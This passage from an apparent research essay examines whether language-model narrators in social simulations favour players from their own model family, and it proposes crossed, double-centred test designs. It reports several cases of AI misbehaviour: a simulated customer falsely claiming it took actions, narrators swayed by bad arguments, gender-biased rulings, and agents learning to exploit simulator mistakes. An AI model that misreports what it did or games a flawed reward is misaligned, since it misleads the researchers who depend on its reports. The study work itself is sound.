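The narrator's memory limits how far a biased ruling can affect the outcome. In the system that Berlaimont and colleagues built, the narrator sees a plot summary, the last three phases of play, and notes stored for particular places on the map. An early ruling that appears in none of these can no longer influence the narrator, although the players may still be acting on it.

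This dependence also makes a hundred rulings from one game much weaker evidence than one ruling from each of a hundred games. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) compares a simulated diplomatic game played in English and in Turkish. Earlier runs used one continuous 30-round game for each language, and the rounds were autocorrelated, meaning that each tended to resemble the ones before it. The revised design uses separate games and clears every agent's context between them. This makes the games independent, but rulings within each game remain linked.

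Running more games averages out luck but not bias, so it gives a more precise estimate of a biased result.

### Players from several families

When players run on models from different families, a biased narrator favors players from its own family. Suppose Maeve runs on a Qwen model, Linnea runs on a Llama model, and a Qwen model narrates. If the two are equally good merchants and nine independent rulings decide who does better, Maeve wins 62% of the time, which would make her look about 86 Elo points stronger. A third merchant on a Gemma model would be at the same disadvantage against Maeve but roughly even with Linnea.

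The conclusions most at risk are rankings of models, such as a finding that one company's model negotiates or leads better than another's. Awuni and colleagues compared several panels of judges with a reference panel that had one judge from each of four families. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate reached a different outcome from the reference in 18.5% of pairwise comparisons. The figure was 22.1% for an all-Qwen panel and 58.3% for an all-Gemma panel, although much of Gemma's figure comes from its tendency to choose whichever response it reads first. A simulation with one narrator resembles a single-family panel, so the choice of narrator could change many close results.

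Assigning each model to a fixed role makes the problem harder to detect. *The Shibboleth Effect* gives each country's role to a particular model, does not rotate the models between roles, and acknowledges this as a confound. A model might do well because it plays a strong country. If a language model also narrated, a player might do well because it was related to the narrator, and the results would not show which explanation was right.

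### One family throughout

When the narrator and all the players belong to one model family, no player has a family advantage over another. If Maeve and Linnea reach for the same basket of pears, the narrator's bias toward one cancels its bias toward the other. The players' final ranking may therefore be about right. But in many attempts the obstacle is the environment rather than another player, and a narrator that is too lenient toward its own family will let more of those attempts succeed.

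Suppose Maeve needs five of nine porters to join her strike, and the porters are background characters whose decisions the narrator makes. If each porter has an even chance of joining, the strike goes ahead in half the runs. If the narrator finds Maeve's appeals slightly more convincing than it should, and each porter's chance rises to 55%, the strike goes ahead in 62% of runs. Every organiser in the simulation would benefit in the same way, so comparing organisers would not reveal the bias. The success rate also rises when the narrator accepts a false premise that the players believe.

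The conclusions at risk are rates and levels, such as how often strikes succeed, how often villages form alliances, or how quickly a dispute turns violent. A storyteller may not mind if strikes succeed too often, but a social scientist often wants to know these figures. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that simulations for social science should be true to real causes and, where possible, make predictions that researchers can check against the real world.

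*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) illustrates the risks of such a design. It simulates a 14-turn military conflict between six nations, all run by the same language model. Each turn, the nations choose from 30 actions, and a component called the world model summarises their choices in the prompt that opens the next turn. The study ran 30 simulations for each of three models and measured the legal and moral risks of the models' choices of targets.

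The nations choose from a fixed list of actions, which leaves less room for bias than free text does, and the measures count the actions chosen regardless of whether they succeed. Bias could still enter through the summaries, since a summary that makes a strike sound restrained may invite a different reply from one that makes it sound reckless. If each model also summarised its own simulations, a comparison between models would reflect both how each model acts and how it describes those actions. Rankings of models across simulations would then be unreliable, though rankings of players within a simulation might still hold.

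Comparisons between two versions of the same simulation are safer. If a researcher adds a strike fund to one version and leaves it out of the other, a constant bias in the narrator's rulings raises the success rate in both, and much of it cancels when the two rates are compared. This fails when the change also affects how the players write. If a language model narrated a game like the one in *The Shibboleth Effect*, switching from English to Turkish could change both how the players behave and how the narrator responds to them.

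### One base model, different scaffolds

In a contest like Concordia's, where every entrant uses the same model, a narrator that favours predictable text would favour scaffolds that let the model reason and write as it usually does. For example, an entrant who lets the model explain its offer in its own way might beat one who makes it calculate a minimum price and state it bluntly, even if the blunt offer is the better strategy. This is an inference, because none of the experiments on judges varied the scaffold.

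A small bias in the rulings could have affected who reached the Contest's final round. In the ranking that selected the finalists, first and fifth place were 26 Elo points apart. If nine equal rulings decided each match, an advantage of about 1.5 percentage points per ruling would produce that gap. In the final round, first and fifth place were 102 Elo points apart, which would take an advantage of nearly 6 percentage points per ruling. An agent built around loss aversion came third in that round, so an unusual decision rule did not prevent a good result.

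A scaffold could also gain an advantage by making a player more persuasive to the narrator. One that asks the model to justify every action will produce more pseudo-logical statements like those in the Call of Cthulhu study, where a bad argument made the same plan more likely to pass. This advantage would not depend on shared lineage, and a narrator from another model family might be just as easy to sway.

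Biased rulings could undermine claims about which scaffolds work and why. Smith and colleagues found that persuasion was the main ability separating the best agents from a simple baseline, but some of that persuasion may have worked on the narrator instead of the other characters. The same doubt applies when researchers replace one component of an agent to find out why it fails, as Vezhnevets and colleagues recommend. A new planning component changes both the agent's plans and the sentences the narrator reads, and either change could raise the score.

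## What interactive simulations show

The most direct test of shared lineage would pair narrators from several model families with players from each of those families, in scenes where the narrator's rulings decide what happens next. None of the experiments described here did this. The Call of Cthulhu study compared families, but it asked its models for single rulings with no later turns.

The next best evidence comes from simulations in which one language model acts and another provides part of its environment. In tests of customer-service agents, the second model plays the customer. In some training methods, it plays the whole environment, including the error messages. The researchers mostly studied whether such simulations are realistic, but some of their published figures allow a comparison of related and unrelated pairs of models.

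### Changing the customer changes the result

Several of these studies use τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, or its successor τ²-bench. The customer gets private instructions, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The agent talks to the customer and can look up and change records in a database. At the end, code checks the result and gives the agent a reward of 1 or 0. The customer can therefore affect the outcome only through what it says and does, whereas a narrator also decides what happens.

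*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept the agent fixed at GPT-5.5 and tried seven models as the customer on 375 tasks in telecoms, airline, retail and banking settings. The agent's mean reward ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on which model played the customer. The study also measured how often each customer followed all of its own instructions.

| Model playing the customer | Same family as the agent? | Agent's mean reward | Conversations in which the customer kept to its instructions |
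|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | No | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | No | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 31B | No | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 26B | No | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Yes | 64.4% | 59.9% |

Jain and Sandhu do not break the results down by family, but their figures show that the agent did worse with customers from its own family, earning an average of 68.2% with the two GPT customers and 76.3% with the other five. This doesn't show a bias against its own family, because both GPT customers were small, cheap models, and GPT-5.4 mini was also the least faithful to its instructions. With only one agent, as with only one judge, general quality can't be separated from a family effect. Jain and Sandhu list a second agent among their next steps.

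*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o agent with customers simulated by different models, including GPT-4o itself. Each customer model went through 115 retail tasks three times. The agent succeeded 67.8% of the time with a GPT-4o customer, 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers could not rule out that newer models had seen the tasks in training.

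They also noticed that results varied less between runs with the GPT-4o customer than with the Sonnet 3.7 customer, and suggested that closer alignment between agent and customer may make results more stable. Three runs are too few to support this, since a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

Neither study shows any sign that a related customer helps the agent, but the differences between individual customers are large enough that they could hide a family effect of a few points.

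### Two agents and five customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also includes a small crossed design, although the researchers did not analyse it as one. They compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks and scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled the people. The score averages six parts: style, how the customer gives out information, how it seeks clarification, how it reacts to errors, and how closely the agent's success rates and the model's ratings of the agent each match those from people. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

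Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the main agent. To check whether the ranking of customers depended on this choice, they repeated the test on five customers with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent.

| Model playing the customer | Score with GPT-5.2 as agent | Score with Gemini 3.1 Pro as agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 79.1 | +4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4 | 66.6 | +4.2 |
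| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 74.6 | +3.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.1 | 65.5 | +3.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.5 | 70.8 | −0.7 |

Switching to the Gemini agent raised the Gemini customers' scores by an average of 4.3 points and the GPT customers' scores by 2.0. A family effect would produce a gap in this direction, but the evidence for one is weak. Without GPT-5 mini, the gap shrinks to 0.9 points, and the researchers ran each customer only once with the Gemini agent. GPT-3.5 Turbo's entire gain comes from one of the score's six parts, the match between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers.

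The score also measures how closely simulated customers resemble people who had talked only to GPT-5.2. A simulated customer could become more lifelike with a related agent without making the agent more successful. The part of the score based on ratings is identical for both agents, so the repeat provides no further evidence on whether simulated customers rate related agents more generously.

### Simulated customers and real people

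Simulated customers tend to be easier to serve than people. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the GPT-5.2 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, reaching 77.8% at best. Those models came from many developers, so shared lineage with the agent cannot be the main reason. The researchers attribute the difference to how the simulated customers behaved. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns were three words or shorter, compared with 29.0% of people's. The models also volunteered more information and complained less.

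A narrator often plays background characters, such as the porters in Fruitville's market. If it makes them as agreeable as these customers, Maeve's strike will succeed too often, no matter which model plays Maeve.

Seshadri and colleagues compared human customers with a simulated customer that ran on GPT-4o, the same model as the agent. They chose 18 tasks on which the agent had succeeded half the time on average with the simulated customer. With people in the United States, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. The gap varied with the difficulty of the task. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed in five attempts with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five.

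Some of the difference on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so new attempts would probably look better even with the same simulated customer. The selection does not explain the drop on the moderately difficult tasks. The simulated pair succeeded about 68% of the time over all the retail tasks, so chance in the selection should have raised later results on the moderately difficult ones.

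The agent also succeeded less often with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with white speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). The gap remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They did not test why, but the agent may handle less familiar ways of writing less well. If a narrator has the same weakness, it may misread the intentions of players who write in an unusual voice, even when every player runs on the narrator's own model.

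Models also rate agents differently than people do. Zhou and colleagues examined ratings by GPT-5.1, a relative of the GPT-5.2 agent. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 steps higher than people did on a three-step scale of how human it seemed. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for task completion.

The high ratings could reflect a preference for models from the same family, but models from other families disagreed with people by similar amounts. On the rating part of the score, the six GPT models average 73.9, the six Claude models 75.0 and the six Gemini models 72.1. These figures measure the size of the disagreement but not its direction, so they cannot rule out a mild preference.

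### When the simulated party reports what happened

The telecoms tasks in *UserProxyBench* come closest to narration. The customer operates a simulated phone through its own tools and tells the agent what happened. In one conversation, Gemma 26B, playing the customer, said it was turning off airplane mode but never used the tool for doing so, and the phone stayed in airplane mode. In another, it said a picture message had gone through, although the latest check had returned a failure.

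A narrator that lets an unsound plan work makes the same kind of false report. Gemma is a Google model and the agent was an OpenAI model, so these false reports can occur without a shared model family. Jain and Sandhu could catch them because program code kept track of the phone's true state, a record that a text-only scene lacks.

Language models are not reliable at catching such errors. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the criteria for judging the customers and then graded their conversations. As a check, the researchers used code to count telecoms conversations in which the customer had failed to take a required action. They found 54 among 658, and the grader had passed 23 of the 54 on every criterion. One of the seven customers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is from the same model family as the grader. The grader was not told which model it was grading, but this does not rule out bias, because the judges that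 preferred text from related models were not told either.

Customers broke their instructions in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. Most often they gave information before the agent asked for it. This changed the agent's chance of success by only about four points, but in successful conversations where it happened, the agent received the same reward with about one fewer tool call on average.

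A narrator could distort a simulation in the same way. If it lets Maeve know the highest price Linnea will pay, the apples may sell just as often, but the two no longer haggle, and a researcher who counts only completed sales would not notice.

### Players who vote for their relatives

Players can also favour one another. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) measured this in a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven players on different models, known to one another only by random labels, talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The five eliminated players then choose a winner from the remaining two. The study covers 999 games and 49 models.

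For the family analysis, Murphy used the final votes in games where the two finalists' models came from different providers. He estimated the regression

$$y_{ij} = \sum_{p} \alpha_p\,[\text{finalist } j \text{ is from provider } p] + \beta\, s_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if voter $i$ chose finalist $j$ and 0 otherwise, $s_{ij}$ is 1 if their models share a provider, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. Each $\alpha_p$ captures how popular provider $p$'s finalists are with unrelated voters. The estimate of $\beta$ is therefore comparable to the lift that Awuni and colleagues calculated for judges.

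Voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own provider, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.7 to 11.8. The figure was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists, 10.4 for Google, 7.5 for xAI and 3.7 for Anthropic, but only OpenAI's was statistically significant on its own. The overall figure is close to the judges' average lift of 6.7 points, and both slightly overstate the bias.

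A small bias in individual votes has an even smaller effect on who wins. Suppose each of the five voters would be equally likely to choose either finalist, except that one voter is related to a finalist and favors it. That vote decides the game only when the other four split two to two, which happens three times in eight. If the relative is 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for the finalist, the finalist's chance of winning rises by about 3 points. If the relative is 15.7 points more likely to do so, it rises by about 6.

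The estimate for OpenAI is probably the least reliable, because $\alpha_p$ treats all of a provider's models as equally popular. OpenAI's models ranged from GPT-5.5, which won 68 of its 152 games, to o4-mini, which won none of its 30. Murphy also removed some models from the pool over time. If OpenAI had more models in the pool when its strongest ones were reaching the final, those finalists would have had more OpenAI models among the voters and also deserved more votes.

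The votes also reflect what happened earlier in the game. Players who share a style may form alliances more easily, and a former ally may vote out of loyalty. In a game that Murphy reproduces in part, two players attacked rivals for "disclosure-policing" and "alliance-accounting". A third player correctly concluded from the matching phrases that the two were coordinating; they had agreed on the approach in private. The published extract doesn't identify the models, but it shows that players can also come to sound alike by talking to one another.

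This bias came from the players alone, since program code counted the votes and announced the result. In a narrated simulation, the narrator could also favour players that share its base model. If Maeve and a rival merchant both run on Qwen models, they may strike deals with each other more readily than with Linnea, and Qwen players would then do well even under a perfectly fair narrator.

### Agents trained in simulated worlds

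Training an agent in a simulated world tests that world harder than a single game does, because the agent adapts to whatever the simulator rewards. If the simulator lets plans succeed that would fail in reality, the agent can learn to rely on them. An agent from the same model family as the simulator might find such plans more easily, since it already tends to make the same mistakes.

Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, used OpenAI models to simulate the worlds and trained small Qwen and Llama models as agents, so the agents and simulators came from different model families. The simulator invented plausible details when they were missing from its reference material, such as a customer's date of birth, address and membership level. A narrator fills gaps in the same way, and a player whose model would generate similar details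 has a better chance of guessing them.

In one method, GPT-5 or o4-mini wrote whole conversations in a single pass, so the same model produced the customer's requests, the agent's actions and the database's replies. Automatic checks made sure that each action used an available tool and had the right format, but not that the database's replies were realistic. The researchers then trained smaller models to reproduce the agent's side.

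The agents improved anyway when Li and colleagues tested them in standard environments outside the simulation. On OfficeBench, which tests office tasks that involve several applications, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model's average score rose from 19.2% to 42.6%. With equal amounts of training data, simulated conversations worked about as well as conversations from real environments on OfficeBench and on a second set of tests. Simulated conversations worked better on τ²-bench, but another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, played the customer in that test, which might have favoured agents trained on OpenAI models' conversations.

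In the other method, the agent learned by trial and error. After each action, o4-mini described the result, and at the end o4-mini judged whether the agent had completed the task. One model was both narrator and scorer, as Gemma may have been in the Concordia Contest. The table shows the scores on OfficeBench tasks that need two or three applications.

| Training of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model | Two applications | Three applications |
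|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then trial and error in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then trial and error in the simulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues suggest that agents learned more from the simulated environment because its feedback was more informative. When an agent tried to book a meeting at a bad time, the real software returned a fixed failure message, while o4-mini's simulated response identified a clash with the lunch break. The extra information improved training, but it would distort a social simulation in which people are supposed to find out such things for themselves.

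The Qwen family supplies both sides in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). The team trained models to simulate seven kinds of environment, including command lines, websites and phones, and used the smaller of its two models, with 35 billion parameters, as the main agent in its experiments. The simulator predicts the next observation from the history of the interaction:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c, o_{\le t}, a_{\le t})$$

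Here $c$ is a prompt that describes the environment, $o_{\le t}$ and $a_{\le t}$ are the observations and actions so far, and $f_\theta$ is the model. A narrator does nearly the same job.

The Qwen Team reports that training in the simulated worlds improved agents on established tests of tool use, such as Tool Decathlon and MCPMark, more than training in real environments alone. If the agents had mainly learned to exploit mistakes they shared with the simulator, they should not have improved this much on outside tests. They could still have learned a few false lessons that caused smaller losses.

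Unlike ordinary narrators, the team's simulator was trained on more than ten million records of interactions with real environments, so its predictions could be compared with what had happened. Such training could correct some of the false beliefs a simulator would otherwise share with related models. The team also tested the simulator on environments' responses to models from other developers, including Claude Opus 4.6.

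Such training is possible in software because a command can be run again to see what it does. Maeve's strike has no comparable record, so a player trained under a narrator from its own model family could learn to expect employers to give in by noon, and no test outside the simulation would correct it.

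## Measuring the effect in a narrated simulation

A researcher could test for a family effect with a crossed design, in which narrators from several model families each rule on players from all of those families. With three families, A, B and C, there are nine combinations of narrator and player. Each run of the Fruitville market uses one of these combinations for the narrator and Maeve, and a fourth family, D, for all the other characters. Otherwise Maeve might do well because the other merchants ran on models from her own family, as when voters in Murphy's elimination game supported finalists from their own provider.

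Maeve has the same scaffold, goals and scenes in every combination. The narrator gives a one-word verdict of success or failure before describing an event. Chen and colleagues required a similar yes-or-no answer in their Call of Cthulhu study. Without an explicit verdict, someone has to infer it from the narrator's prose, and a language model used for this would also belong to a model family.

### Why the judges' formula fails

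Let $S(n,p)$ be the success rate of players from family $p$ under narrators from family $n$. It splits into the same four parts as a judge's support:

$$S(n,p) = \mu + a_n + b_p + \gamma_{np}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_n$ is the narrator's leniency, $b_p$ is the player's skill, and $\gamma_{np}$ is whatever leniency and skill do not explain. The family effect is $\gamma_{ff}$, the value of $\gamma_{np}$ when narrator and player are from the same family.

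Awuni and colleagues isolated this term by keeping the candidate fixed and changing the judge. That worked because their judges divided a fixed total, which made $a_n$ zero. Narrators do not divide a fixed total. One narrator may let nine attempts in ten succeed and another only four. With $K$ families, comparing narrators on the same player gives

$$S(f,f) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{n \neq f} S(n,f) = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(a_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

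so a lenient narrator looks biased towards its own family. Comparing players under the same narrator gives $\frac{K}{K-1}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, so a skilled player's narrator looks biased.

Subtracting both averages removes both problems:

$$\hat{\gamma}_{ff} = S(f,f) - \bar{S}_{\text{narrator } f} - \bar{S}_{\text{player } f} + \bar{S}$$

The last term adds back the grand mean, because subtracting the other two averages removes it twice. Awuni and colleagues used this calculation, called double-centring, to check their estimator, but for narrators it has to be the estimator itself.

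### A worked grid

The success rates below are invented. Narrator A is the most lenient, and player A is the most skilled.

| | Player A | Player B | Player C | Narrator's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator A | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Narrator B | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Narrator C | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Player's average | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

For family A, double-centring gives $0.69 - 0.60 - 0.55 + 0.50 = 0.04$. The next table compares the three methods.

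| Family | Players compared under one narrator | Narrators compared on one player | Both averages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.135 | +0.21 | +0.04 |
| B | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| C | −0.015 | −0.09 | +0.04 |

Both simple comparisons make A look strongly biased toward its own family and C look slightly biased against its own, although the family effect is the same for all three narrators. The comparison that works for judges does worst here because the narrators differ more in leniency than the players do in skill.

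The other six cells each have an estimate of −0.02, so an attempt is six percentage points more likely to succeed under a related narrator than under an unrelated one, after accounting for leniency and skill. The estimate for a matching cell is only four points because the bonus also raises the averages that the formula subtracts.

If families differ in how much they favour relatives, these estimates need more care. Suppose narrator $f$ adds $\delta_f$ to its relatives' success rate and nothing else departs from leniency and skill. Then

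$$\hat{\gamma}_{ff} = \left(1 - \frac{2}{K}\right)\delta_f + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{g}\delta_g$$

If only narrator A is biased, by 18 points, a three-family grid gives an estimate of 8 points for A and 2 points each for B and C, so B and C look slightly biased even though they are fair. With two families, both narrators get the same estimate. A two-by-two grid can therefore show that a family effect exists, but not which narrator causes it. The estimates also assume that no other effects are present, and hidden links between families, like the one that may exist between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, break that assumption.

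### The same calculation on published scores

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, provides a real grid in which judges could be generous to everyone. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six versions then graded all the answers. As a share of full marks, the average scores were:

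| | Luna's answers | Sonnet's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Luna as judge | 0.874 | 0.886 |
| Sonnet as judge | 0.861 | 0.864 |

Luna scored both sets of answers higher than Sonnet did. The family effect in a two-by-two grid is the difference between the two rows' differences, $(0.874 - 0.886) - (0.861 - 0.864) = -0.009$, which is tiny, about one point against answers from the judge's own family. Lin describes each family as scoring the other's answers slightly higher, but only Luna did, since Sonnet scored its own answers 0.003 higher.

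Lin's judges had a marking scheme, which usually included the official answer. On a subset of the questions, Lin removed the scheme and then the official answer as well. Without either, agreement between judges fell from 0.888 to 0.628 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and scores rose by 7.4 points. Narrators rarely have an official answer, so the small family effect may not carry over to them. Lin also had only one model per family, so could not separate a judge's preference for its family from its preference for itself. A test of narrators needs at least two models per family, so that a narrator can rule on a different model from its own family.

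*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses a larger grid, in which 12 models judged one another's responses to health questions. The study took the difference between each judge's score for a model and a reference score, then subtracted that judge's average difference. This removes the judge's leniency but leaves any error that the judges share about a particular model. Subtracting each model's average difference as well would remove that error and cancel out the reference score.

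Applying this extra step to the published figures raises GPT-5's bonus for itself from 4.6 to 8.4 points, because most of the other judges underrated GPT-5. It lowers the four-billion-parameter Gemma model's bonus for itself from 10.9 to 8.5, because several unrelated judges overrated that model too. The small Gemma model still favours its two larger relatives, by 8.7 and 6.4 points. But the two larger Gemma judges score their relatives only about 0.1 points above expectation on average, so most of the apparent Gemma family preference comes from the small model.

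### Leniency is not always a constant

Double-centring assumes that a lenient narrator adds the same number of points for everyone, which is impossible when success rates are close to 100%. Suppose a strict but fair narrator lets a weak player succeed 50% of the time and a strong one 60%. A lenient, equally fair narrator multiplies everyone's odds by nine, which gives 90% and 93%. The gap between the players shrinks from ten points to three. If the strong player is related to the strict narrator, the grid shows a spurious family effect of about seven points.

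Repeating the calculation with log-odds, $\ln\frac{S}{1-S}$, fixes this because the gap between these two players is then the same under both narrators. A family effect that appears on only one scale is weak evidence. In the worked grid, the result holds on both scales, since the matching cells are between 0.16 and 0.18 in log-odds, or about four points near even odds.

Narrators may also differ in how much a plan's quality affects their rulings. If narrator A is better at telling good plans from bad ones and player A makes the best plans, the cell for that pair will be high even without favouritism. Spiliopoulou and colleagues allowed for this by giving each judge its own slope on the human score. A test of narrators could do the same if people rated a sample of the players' plans without seeing the rulings.

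### Replaying recorded actions

The procedure that takes less compute is to record players' actions once and show the same actions to every narrator. Each narrator reads the scene up to a recorded action and rules on that action, and the researcher discards the ruling before moving on to the next recorded scene. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study of simulated users of coding agents, similarly gives every simulator the same recorded conversation up to a user's reply and compares what each simulator writes next with what the user wrote.

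Replay gives different narrators the same action in the same scene, so any disagreement between their rulings comes from the narrators. The actions of every player family must also come from the same scenes, unlike in the Call of Cthulhu study, where each model wrote its own scenes.

The recording contains an earlier narrator's prose, which can itself create a family effect. If a model from family A narrated the recording, narrator A reads a scene in a familiar style, and the players have already adapted to rulings like its own. A narrator from family D, which is outside the grid, would avoid this. Alternatively, a person could replace the earlier narration with a short summary of each scene.

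Replaying recorded player actions cannot show what a narrator's ruling leads to. If the recorded narrator let Maeve into the warehouse but the narrator under test keeps the door locked, her next recorded action, inspecting the apples inside, no longer makes sense. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with replayed user sessions, where the record no longer specifies the correct response at every turn once the agent behaves differently.

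### Letting whole runs diverge

The other procedure is to run the whole simulation separately for each combination, so that the players respond to their own narrator's rulings. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a study of role-playing agents, uses a crossed design of this kind. Five simulated users each talk freely with 16 agents, using ten characters and two repeats, for 1,600 conversations. No agent continues a conversation that another agent started. The conversations have no narrator, so a narrated simulation would need to add one to this design.

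Full runs measure what most users of a simulation care about, such as how often the strike succeeds, and they include any effects that compound over turns. They are worse at showing why outcomes differ, because once two narrators have ruled differently, they are no longer ruling on the same actions. A lenient narrator may encourage Maeve to attempt bolder plans, which fail more often, so her success rate per ruling falls even though she achieves more. The researcher should therefore apply the double-centred formula to the final outcome of each run as well as to the rulings.

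Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly a replay diverges from what actually happens when the model changes partway through a task. The agents, a small and a larger Qwen3 model, tried to fix software bugs. Gonuguntla rebuilt the state of the computer at 30% or 70% of the way through a recorded attempt, then had either the other model or, as a control, the same model continue from there.

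When the other model took over early, it chose a different first action about three-quarters of the time, compared with 6% to 35% in the controls. Only 3% to 8% of the later states in the recording still matched what happened. Swapping models changed whether the bug was fixed in five branches, compared with none of the 359 control branches. Because so few outcomes changed and the agents fixed at most 3% of the bugs to begin with, the evidence about actions is much stronger than the evidence about outcomes. The experiment swapped the acting model, not the environment, so a new narrator might change a scene faster or slower.

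Comparing two narrators also requires control branches, to show how much a single narrator's output varies between runs. Gonuguntla set the models to pick the most probable word every time, which should make them repeat themselves exactly. The small model's control branches still diverged from the recording in at least 90% of cases, and the larger model's in about half, probably because of how the software ran the models.

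It might seem possible to avoid new runs by reweighting old ones. A run recorded under narrator $p$ would count more if narrator $q$ would have been likely to write the same events $e_t$ after the same history $h_t$:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{q(e_t \mid h_t)}{p(e_t \mid h_t)}$$

If the ratio at each turn is typically one half, the weight after 20 turns is about one in a million, and a few unusual runs dominate the average. Gonuguntla expects this problem with coding agents, because long tasks and free text make the ratios extreme. Narrators also write free text, so they would probably have the same problem.

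A compromise is to save a run at a chosen moment and continue it several times. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the agent's context, the state of the environment and the conversation so that a run can resume from that point. For a narrator test, the researcher could save Fruitville just before the porters' meeting and continue it twice each with narrators A, B and C. All the continuations start from the same facts, and each narrator's decisions then affect the rest of its run.

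| | Replay of recorded actions | Full runs | Runs continued from a saved point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do narrators rule on identical actions? | Yes | Only at the start | Only for the first ruling |
| Can players respond to the rulings? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Best used to measure | Bias in a single ruling | Effect on final outcomes | Effect of one important ruling |

### Finding the cause

A positive family effect could come from familiar wording or from beliefs that the narrator and player share. Rewording the players' actions helps to separate these two causes. A model from each family rewrites every action without changing the plan, so that narrator A rules on player A's plan in B's words and on player B's plan in A's words. The narrator is responding to style if it favors its own family's wording, but shared beliefs are a better explanation if it favors its own family's plans even in the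 other family's words. *SWE-WhatIf* paraphrased recorded conversations to check that its results did not depend on the exact wording.

The rewrites need checking, because a model may repair a bad plan or drop a weak argument. They should also be of similar length. In the Call of Cthulhu study, Claude's pseudo-logical statements averaged 61.7 tokens, against 26.0 for GPT's and 32.5 for Gemini's, so a narrator could have responded to length as much as to the model family's style.

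The researcher should also record the average log-probability that the narrator's model assigns to each action, given the narrator's full prompt. This requires a model that returns probabilities for text it did not write, which many commercial models do not. The researcher can then compare several wordings of one plan under one narrator to see whether the more predictable versions succeed more often. Awuni and colleagues called for this direct test of predictability.

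The test should include some situations where the right ruling is known. For example, Maeve cannot buy a four-coin basket with three coins, but she can pick up an apple from her own stall. Lin had an empty answer sheet and a sheet of official answers graded along with the others. The empty sheet scored zero all 432 times, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. Such cases show that a narrator can make basic rulings, but they are too easy to reveal a slight bias. The test also needs plausible plans that fail, such as the vinegar trick, and several people should agree on those rulings in advance.

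On these cases, the researcher can count false successes separately. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* divides a judge's rate of false passes for related models by its rate for unrelated ones. This ratio is hard to interpret when mistakes are rare. For GPT-5 judging its own code, the equivalent ratio was 20, but 97% of GPT-5's verdicts overall were correct. The ratio also compares players under one narrator, so a player whose bad plans convince every narrator will make the narrator that shares its base model look biased. The researcher can avoid this by putting the false-success rates in a grid of narrators and players, then removing each narrator's and each player's average, preferably in log-odds.

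Sometimes nobody knows the right ruling, but two cases should clearly get the same one. Berlaimont and colleagues found that their judge model rejected a female character's plan to explore a dungeon alone, on the grounds that she was a girl, but accepted the same plan from a male character. A researcher can change a name or an irrelevant detail and count how often the ruling changes. This measures other biases that could be mistaken for a family effect, for example if one family's players tend to choose female characters.

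### How many rulings the test needs

In a two-by-two grid, the family effect is a difference between two differences, so it contains the random error of all four cells. With $n$ independent rulings in each cell and success rates near one half, its variance is $4 \times 0.25/n = 1/n$. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of five points at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs

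$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 3{,}100$$

rulings per cell, or about 12,500 in all. A test with 300 rulings per cell would reliably detect only effects of about 16 points.

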